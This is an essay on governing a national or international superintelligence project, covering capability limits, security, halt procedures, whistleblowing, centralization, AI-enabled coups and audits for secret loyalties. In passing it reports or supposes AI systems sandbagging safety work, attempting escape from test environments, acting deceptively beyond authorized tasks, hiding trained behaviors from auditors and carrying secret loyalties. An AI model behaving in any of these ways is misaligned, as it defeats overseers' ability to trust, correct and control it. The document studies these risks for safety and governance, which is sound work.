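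Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought a perplexity limit would push laboratories toward more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful actions. This can make a model much better at long tasks without making it better at predicting text, so a model could become more dangerous while staying within the limit.

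The board of a single government project could combine several tests and would not need a number that rival companies could agree on. But a research team that needed the board's permission would have reason to game the tests. Raw computing power would be a poor substitute because, as Barnett and Scher point out, better algorithms get more capability from the same amount of computing power. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore ties some reports to "effective compute", which also counts gains from better algorithms. Barnett and Scher list how to calculate it as an open question.

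Barnett and Scher also ask which safety research should be ready to hand over to AI systems. Human experts will be short of time when AI systems take over the work, so Barnett and Scher want researchers to write down the open problems now, including which experiments to run, and to identify problems that would benefit from large amounts of cheap, mediocre labor. AI systems could also work on cybersecurity or forecasting. This preparation would be useful, but a misaligned AI system could do its safety work badly on purpose, so the project would need a way to catch bad work before relying on the results.

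### Security against theft and sabotage

Safety rules won't help much if a rival steals the model and runs it without those rules. For *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) spent a year interviewing more than 100 specialists, including former special forces operators, intelligence professionals and AI researchers. They conclude that the United States has no real lead to protect until it secures its laboratories.

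In November 2024, Harris and Harris toured an AI data center worth about $2 billion with former special forces and intelligence personnel. One operator thought a sabotage attack costing less than $20,000 could destroy a key component, and the site's head of security estimated that repairs would take at least six months. Harris and Harris withhold the method, so readers can't check the estimate, but they say the cheapest versions of the attack would be easy to block.

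Sabotage can also lead to theft. If an attacker disabled the most secure data center, the project's leaders would have to stop work or move the model somewhere less safe. Harris and Harris therefore want new data centers in remote places, with components from trusted suppliers and intelligence agencies involved in designing the chips. Staff would undergo continuous monitoring and might have to hand over personal phones and laptops. The project would also run offensive operations against foreign spies and rival AI programs from the beginning.

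These security measures would slow the project down. One expert told Harris and Harris that protection against most operations by leading cyber powers would take at least 18 months to two years, and that the highest level of protection would almost certainly require new buildings. Security alone could therefore take far longer than the three-month safety delay that Aschenbrenner imagined the country agonizing over. Recruitment would suffer too. A senior researcher at one leading laboratory said that well over half of such researchers were born abroad, and many might fail the vetting or refuse to move. Harris and Harris suggest faster background checks and tools that make secure work easier.

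The loss of openness is harder to reduce. Tighter secrecy means fewer people see evidence of danger, and those who do have fewer people to tell. Harris and Harris recognize this and want overseers to talk to researchers directly instead of hearing everything through management. They also want strong protection for whistleblowers and a duty to report problems.

### From a warning sign to an order

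Under Hastings-Woodhouse's rules, even a junior employee who saw a model trying to break out of its test environment could have the training run stopped at once by telling one designated person. Senior staff would take turns in this role and avoid contact with the model during their turn, so that the model could not talk them out of acting. Within about an hour, the employee would explain the decision to the internal compliance and risk monitoring teams. If those teams found the threat credible, the board and a senior official would hear of it a few hours later. The president could also order a halt, but only through the designated person, because the data center would have no outside connection that allowed a remote shutdown.

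A spy could use the power to halt training to sabotage the project. Hastings-Woodhouse considers letting staff only request a halt, but a dangerous model might do irreversible harm while reviewers discussed the request. She would limit the damage from false alarms by requiring senior approval for any pause longer than about an hour. She also wants a supermajority of the board to approve a restart, so a divided board might be unable either to extend a pause or to end it. The rules would need to say that training stays off in that case.

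For less urgent disagreements, she proposes a dissent channel like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's, in which a three-person panel reviews an employee's technical objection. A representative could present the objection so that the employee stays anonymous.

Harris and Harris would divide the largest decisions among leaders responsible for strategy, security and control of the AI. They would add a technical expert on control who had some authority over the whole project and reported directly to its leadership. Their grounds for stopping include a serious security breach, evidence that people could not control a superintelligence, and signs that oversight was failing. This is a more realistic picture of who would want a say, but it means leaders would discuss the race with China in the same meeting as the evidence about the model.

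Barnett and Scher doubt that procedures are enough unless the project's leaders believe a catastrophe could happen. They ask how to get leaders to acknowledge the risk explicitly, and how outsiders could check that the project keeps its commitments, for instance through whistleblowers or external verification. They also suggest fire drills and simulated whistleblowing. A drill would at least show whether the procedure for halting work functions before the project needs to use it.

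A developer can act on bad test results despite competition. OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorized tasks. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic also reported slowing some training after a series of misalignment incidents.

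But shelving a product is easier than stopping a national project. OpenAI had other models to sell, and a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, according to the writer Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195*. A company also has customers and lawsuits to worry about. In a government project, the important decision would be whether to keep training the models and using them internally. To stop, its leaders would have to tell a president that a rival might catch up in the meantime.

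The project's leaders might not hear bad news if their staff felt unsafe reporting it. On October 9, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust" over sensitive information. The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI says that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. The public evidence doesn't establish who is right, but it shows that a rule to protect secrets can conflict with a duty to inform evaluators. The researchers also feared that the company's messages about the case had already discouraged dissent.

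The conflict would be worse in a project full of classified information, where an unauthorized disclosure could be a crime. Government contractors have whistleblower protection that covers reports of "a substantial and specific danger" to the public. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks such a danger is hard to prove for a risk as uncertain as AI, and suggests protecting anyone who reasonably believes a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. Even then, the government could revoke a researcher's security clearance, and courts rarely review those decisions.

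### Turning toward an Off Switch

Barnett and Scher are more interested in how a project could recognize that its whole strategy was too dangerous than in a pause over one model, which might end after a repair. They want a safety plan under which developers either build aligned AI or find out in time that they can't. The evidence could come from tests of dangerous capabilities, forecasts, and experiments with deliberately misaligned models. It could also come from failures on easier problems. If developers can't stop users from tricking a model into breaking its rules, they will probably also fail to instill more complicated safety properties. The project would be forced to stop only if it had decided beforehand which results would count as failure.

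The project would then have to change its purpose and start building an Off Switch. Barnett and Scher suggest the minimum version of the Off Switch might cover only the United States, with several levels of restriction for different dangers. They also ask who would have the authority to make the change, and how to give leaders a reason to accept it when they might have to give up power.

Other countries would also have to stop, or at least slow down. Hastings-Woodhouse would have the government tell China that it had paused, offer evidence of the danger that could be verified, and seek a treaty. Barnett and Scher list measures that could reduce racing earlier:

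- scientific collaboration on safety, including shared research and demonstrations of misaligned AI
- promises to share the benefits, for example by reserving computing power for other countries
- models whose published specifications rule out aggression
- ways for countries to verify each other's claims

Most of these take little effort, but a rival could easily dismiss a promise it had no means to check. Barnett and Scher themselves think binding commitments to share benefits are probably not technically feasible yet. Better intelligence could help even without an agreement. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the office that tracks China to be separate from the developers, who might exaggerate Chinese progress to justify going faster. She cites the Manhattan Project, whose scientists accepted extra risks partly because they overestimated Germany's program.

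Harris and Harris recommend nearly the opposite. They want the project to actively delay China's AI development, and none of the national security professionals they interviewed took cooperation with China or Russia seriously. They argue that building superintelligence would provoke retaliation anyway. That may be true, but a government that had been sabotaging Chinese data centers would have trouble persuading Beijing that its pause was genuine.

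Both proposals nevertheless include work on chips that could enforce an agreement even if the parties don't trust each other. Hastings-Woodhouse would put this research outside the secret core of the project so that other countries could join it, and notes that in 1988 American and Soviet scientists jointly tested ways to verify a nuclear treaty. She cites one estimate that prototypes would take about 18 months of concerted work, and a RAND finding that developing and deploying the chips could take several years. If a project began this research only after its first serious warning, it would probably have to stop before it could check whether others had stopped.

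## One project or several, and the risk of a seizure of power

Hastings-Woodhouse's rules assume a single project, but the government could also supervise several separate companies. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson compare the two arrangements in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024, updated March 2025), published by Forethought, a research organization in Oxford that studies how the world might handle very advanced AI. They find it very unclear whether centralization, which means reducing the number of projects that train frontier models to one, would be good or bad. Their best guess is that it would do more harm than good, because it would concentrate power.

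### Racing and theft

Competition between American companies gives each of them a reason to neglect safety, and a merger would end that competition. Hadshar and Davidson expect the benefit to be smaller than it looks, because teams inside one project might still race each other, and regulation could restrain the companies without a merger. Competition also has some benefits, since companies scrutinize each other's systems and publish safety research to look more responsible than their rivals.

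The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling American chips would probably speed up development, and a longer lead would leave more time for caution. But bureaucracy could slow the project down, and China might merge its own developers in response, or blockade Taiwan. Suppose several US companies would reach a dangerous capability in 24 months and China would reach it in 30. If a merger brought the American date forward to 18 months, the US lead would double from six months to 12, unless China's reaction changed its own date.

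| Case | US date (months) | China's date (months) | Margin for caution (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several companies | 24 | 30 | 6 |
| Merger, and China does not react | 18 | 30 | 12 |
| Merger, and China speeds up | 18 | 22 | 4 |

The merger widens the margin only if it speeds up the United States more than it speeds up China. In the last row, the United States gains six months and China gains eight, so the margin shrinks by two months. China would also reach the capability in month 22, instead of month 30 with separate companies, so everyone would have eight months less to prepare for the danger.

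A four-month lead over China could still be more useful than a six-month one if a single project could use it for safety. The six months are the country's lead over China, not any one company's lead over its rivals, so a company that paused for that long would lose its place to an American competitor first. Aschenbrenner therefore says that Western laboratories would have to coordinate before they could use any of their lead for safety. A merger would solve that problem, but so might a law that made every company pause at once. Hadshar and Davidson add that it would be politically harder for a project founded to beat China to stop at the crucial moment, even with a longer lead.

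Theft could wipe out the margin in any of these cases. One project would have fewer systems to defend, and more money and government help for defending them. It would also be a more tempting target, so serious attacks might begin earlier. Hadshar and Davidson conclude that centralization would probably do more to keep models away from terrorists than from China, which has the skill to steal them and would try harder. They say they aren't security experts, but they think the government could secure several companies instead. Harris and Harris's research counts against this view, because if the highest level of protection requires new buildings, each company would need its own site or have to share one.

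### How a few people could seize power

Hadshar and Davidson favor several projects mainly because a single one would concentrate power. They argue that a single project would have no Western rival with the expertise and motive to expose its misconduct. It would also have less reason to sell its best systems, so everyone else would be left with weaker AI. And it would be closer to the government, because the president can involve himself more deeply in one project than in several.

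People who seize power have always needed many others to cooperate, and sometimes the others refuse. The Soviet coup of August 1991 collapsed after elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament building. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar, explains that AI that could do the work of soldiers and officials would remove this obstacle.

The project's own researchers would probably be among the first people AI replaced. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) reports that AI agents write more than 90 percent of the code added to Anthropic's codebase. By August they led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work, up from less than 1 percent in February. Automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agent activity there each week, and people read about 50 of them. People still set the broad direction of research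 and make the major decisions, such as whether to release a model. The paper's concern is misaligned AI, but the same figures matter for a coup, because when fewer people take part in the work, fewer can notice that a leader is misusing it or refuse to help.

The leaders of a centralized project could keep the strongest system for themselves. They might use it to plan strategy, break into computer networks or design weapons, while Congress, the courts and the press had only weaker models. Their opponents could defend themselves if another company had a system nearly as good, but under a centralized project no other company would.

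A few people with control over training could also give the system a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve a particular person or group. If that system helped to train its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them. The armed forces might then build the project's models into drones, command systems and cyber defenses without knowing that these would obey that person or group in a crisis.

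A president might not need to build a secret loyalty into AI. He could openly require military AI to obey his orders, including illegal ones, and no soldier would be there to refuse. Armed forces still depend on people, so this would not work with today's machines. A leader could also take power more slowly, without robot soldiers, by using AI to replace the officials most likely to object and then gradually weakening the courts and elections.

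### Whether auditors could find a secret loyalty

Public criticism and market pressure may be enough to deal with a model's loyalty if its developer admits to it, but *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) argues that they won't catch a loyalty designed to stay hidden. The paper reports that one deployed frontier model systematically consulted a particular individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This is far less serious than a coup, but it shows that a model in public use can favor one person.

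Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* describes how Kwon and colleagues classify secret loyalties. At one extreme, a model might wait for one exact trigger and then take one fixed action. At the other, it might decide for itself when and how to help the person it serves. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger could easily miss the simple version. The more flexible version would be more useful to a plotter, but it would affect the model's behavior in more situations, giving an auditor more chances to detect it.

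The best evidence on detecting hidden behaviors in AI models comes from *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The researchers built 56 test models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and trained them not to confess. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behavior, succeeding if any guess was right. It succeeded in 35.5 percent of attempts using ordinary conversation alone, and in 58 percent with the best tool, which had another model write a wide variety of prompts.

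Most of that improvement came from models that had learned their behavior by reading documents about it. It largely disappeared for models that had learned from examples and then gone through the tougher training against confession. These results cover all 14 behaviors, not only loyalties. The investigator was a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, so a stronger one might do better. Less encouragingly for a government board, tools for looking inside a model did worse than the best methods of questioning it from outside, so access to the weights may give official auditors less of an advantage than they would hope. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, also from 2026, reports that outside audits rarely found a planted loyalty, even when the auditors knew whom it served.

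Kwon and colleagues see one advantage for defenders in that a secret loyalty has to benefit someone, whereas ordinary misalignment could take almost any form. Auditors could list the people and governments with the motive and opportunity to plant one, and test the model's behavior toward each. In a national project, the list would have to include the president and the project's director, and whoever compiled it would need enough independence to name them.

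### Safeguards, and what would stop the project from dropping them

Hadshar and Davidson ask what would concretely stop a centralized project from ignoring its checks and balances once it had enormous power, and say they have not seen a convincing answer. A company that stops selling good products loses customers to competitors, but a centralized project that ignored its checks would only be breaking a rule. A safeguard is therefore more likely to last if someone outside the project already holds something that the project needs or can't take back.

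One of their proposals would limit the project to the main training and safety tests. The project would have to share models close to its best with several private companies, which would adapt them and sell access. The companies and their customers would object loudly if the supply stopped. But the government could answer that the newest model was too dangerous to share, and that argument would get stronger as the models improved. The June order against Anthropic's models showed how quickly officials can cut off access. A firmer version would have the project sell the weights of slightly older models, trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. Officials would struggle to recall weights that companies already held, but each copy would give thieves another target.

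Congress could also limit what the project may own or do. Hadshar and Davidson suggest restricting its right to earn money, buy advertising, invest in media companies or lobby politicians. A project with no income of its own would have to ask Congress for money every year, and Congress could refuse if the project broke the rules. That threat would be much weaker once the data centers were running and the AI could earn or save large sums, because the project would depend less on the next appropriation.

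Outsiders can judge these dangers only if they know what the project's systems can do. Companies now choose whether to disclose how much of their research AI carries out, and each uses its own measures. Pistillo and colleagues want a federal standards body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, to set a common minimum for these disclosures. Under a national project, that body would ask another part of the same administration for the figures. The project could classify them, and nobody outside could force it to publish. A fixed reporting schedule would help a little, because Congress and the public would notice a missing report.

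One weakness of auditing whom the AI obeys is that the project controls access to the model. Congress could make further funding depend on a completed audit and have the auditors report to it directly. The auditors would also need their own AI, because a system from the same project might share the loyalty they were looking for. They could most easily get an independent system from a competing developer, but centralization would have removed the competitors. An audit for hidden loyalties would also miss a model that openly obeyed the president in everything. Guarding against that would take a published rule on which orders the AI must refuse, and tests of whether it refuses them.

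Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also want more than one branch of government to have access to the strongest systems. Congress could use AI to examine the project's spending, and courts could use it to understand technical evidence. But if both relied on the executive's data centers, an official could cut off their access within minutes. They would be safer if their own staff ran separate copies on computers they controlled. Separate copies wouldn't help if they all had the same secret loyalty, so this safeguard depends on the audits.

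Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that the project's geopolitics division prepare a response plan for an internal power grab. The plotters might control that division, so people outside the project would need a copy of the plan and the authority to carry it out.

### Whether private control would be safer

Aschenbrenner considers private control the greater danger. He thinks the head of a private laboratory with superintelligence could plausibly overthrow the government. In *Situational Awareness* he points out that the US military could already seize power if it wanted to, but courts, laws and generals who refuse illegal orders have long prevented that. Nobody proposes to make nuclear weapons safer by giving several companies their own arsenals. He writes that the special governance arrangements of AI companies "collapsed the first time they were tested", presumably referring to November 2023,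 when OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman and had to take him back within days.

This is a strong case against leaving superintelligence to unsupervised companies, but a much weaker defense of a single government project. In a footnote, Aschenbrenner says that a chief executive would not need his employees' help with a coup, because AI would have replaced most of them by then. The project's director would not need employees' help either. AI could eventually replace the generals too, and their refusal is one of the checks that Aschenbrenner relies on. Constitutional checks have worked partly because carrying out an illegal order takes many people, and AI could remove that need.

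Barnett and Scher doubt that several companies would spread power more evenly. They expect current AI development to produce massive inequality even with many developers, and they say someone who wanted to seize power could still use methods such as extortion. They accept that several developers may make a power grab less likely, but consider the net effect unclear. They also suggest that centralization might be crucial for the government to keep its monopoly on violence.

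The events of 2026 give some support to both sides. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms showed the independence that Hadshar and Davidson want to preserve. But the ban that followed was also a warning to Anthropic's competitors, and having several companies is less of a check if they all fear the same president.

Part of the disagreement is about misalignment. Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 percent, lower than many people who study the question do, so they give more weight to the risk of human tyranny. Barnett and Scher think loss of control is the default outcome if anyone builds superintelligence soon. Someone who agreed with them might accept more concentrated power in exchange for a real chance to stop its development.

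### An international project

Allied governments could provide a check that does not depend on American institutions. Aschenbrenner wanted a coalition of democracies, partly for this reason. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets out a detailed version, modeled on Intelsat, the international organization that built the first global satellite communications network.

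The nine founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would have 52 percent of the votes, enough to settle most questions alone. Major decisions, such as what goals to give the AI and whether to deploy it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, so the United States could block a major decision but not make one alone. Leaders of all the founding countries would have access to kill switches for the data centers. If the technology allowed it, each founder would hold one part of the encrypted model weights, and six of the nine would have to agree to unlock them.

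These arrangements answer Hadshar and Davidson's question better than most domestic safeguards do, because other governments would hold physical means to stop the project. But half of the computing power would be on American soil, and computers have to decrypt weights to run a model, so a determined US government might still find a way to copy the weights. Washington would also have to accept the plan. Forethought thinks allies could offer money, talent and a secure supply of chips, and could threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment. It considers the proposal tentative, worries about bureaucracy and bad decisions, and says in *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) that it does not plan to pursue most of this work further.

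### What the project would do if it won

Even a project with aligned AI and a long lead would need to know what to do with them. Barnett and Scher ask what a decisive strategic advantage would consist of. They think it may be much safer to aim at a specific capability than to build superintelligence and then look for a use, because the AI would not have to be as intelligent. Possible targets they suggest are strong defensive technology, or AI workers that could make the country much richer without further advances in capability. The government might then demonstrate what it had, promise not to attack and offer other countries a share of the benefits.

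Barnett and Scher leave open whether any of this would be enough. Wealth alone does not disarm a nuclear power, and a rival might not believe the promises. They also ask how little the United States could interfere in other countries and still keep the world stable. Stopping everyone else from building dangerous AI might require it to monitor computer use worldwide, and the same surveillance would be useful to a dictator. Their preferred policy has a version of this problem, since they acknowledge that central control of computing power during a Halt would bring a major risk of authoritarian rule.

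Strict safeguards also have drawbacks. Barnett and Scher count it as a failure if the project builds superintelligence and then can't use it because people fear abuse. A president who needed broad consent for each use might act too late in an emergency, but without any consent requirement, a president could use the emergency to stay in power.

They want the winner to stabilize the world and leave time for careful thought about humanity's future. They ask how it could do so without making authoritarian rule permanent, but offer no answer. Under Forethought's draft treaty, the rules would at least be provisional, and members would have to agree on permanent ones within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Congress could similarly put an expiry date on an American project's powers, but it would have to do so before the project was strong enough to ignore it.
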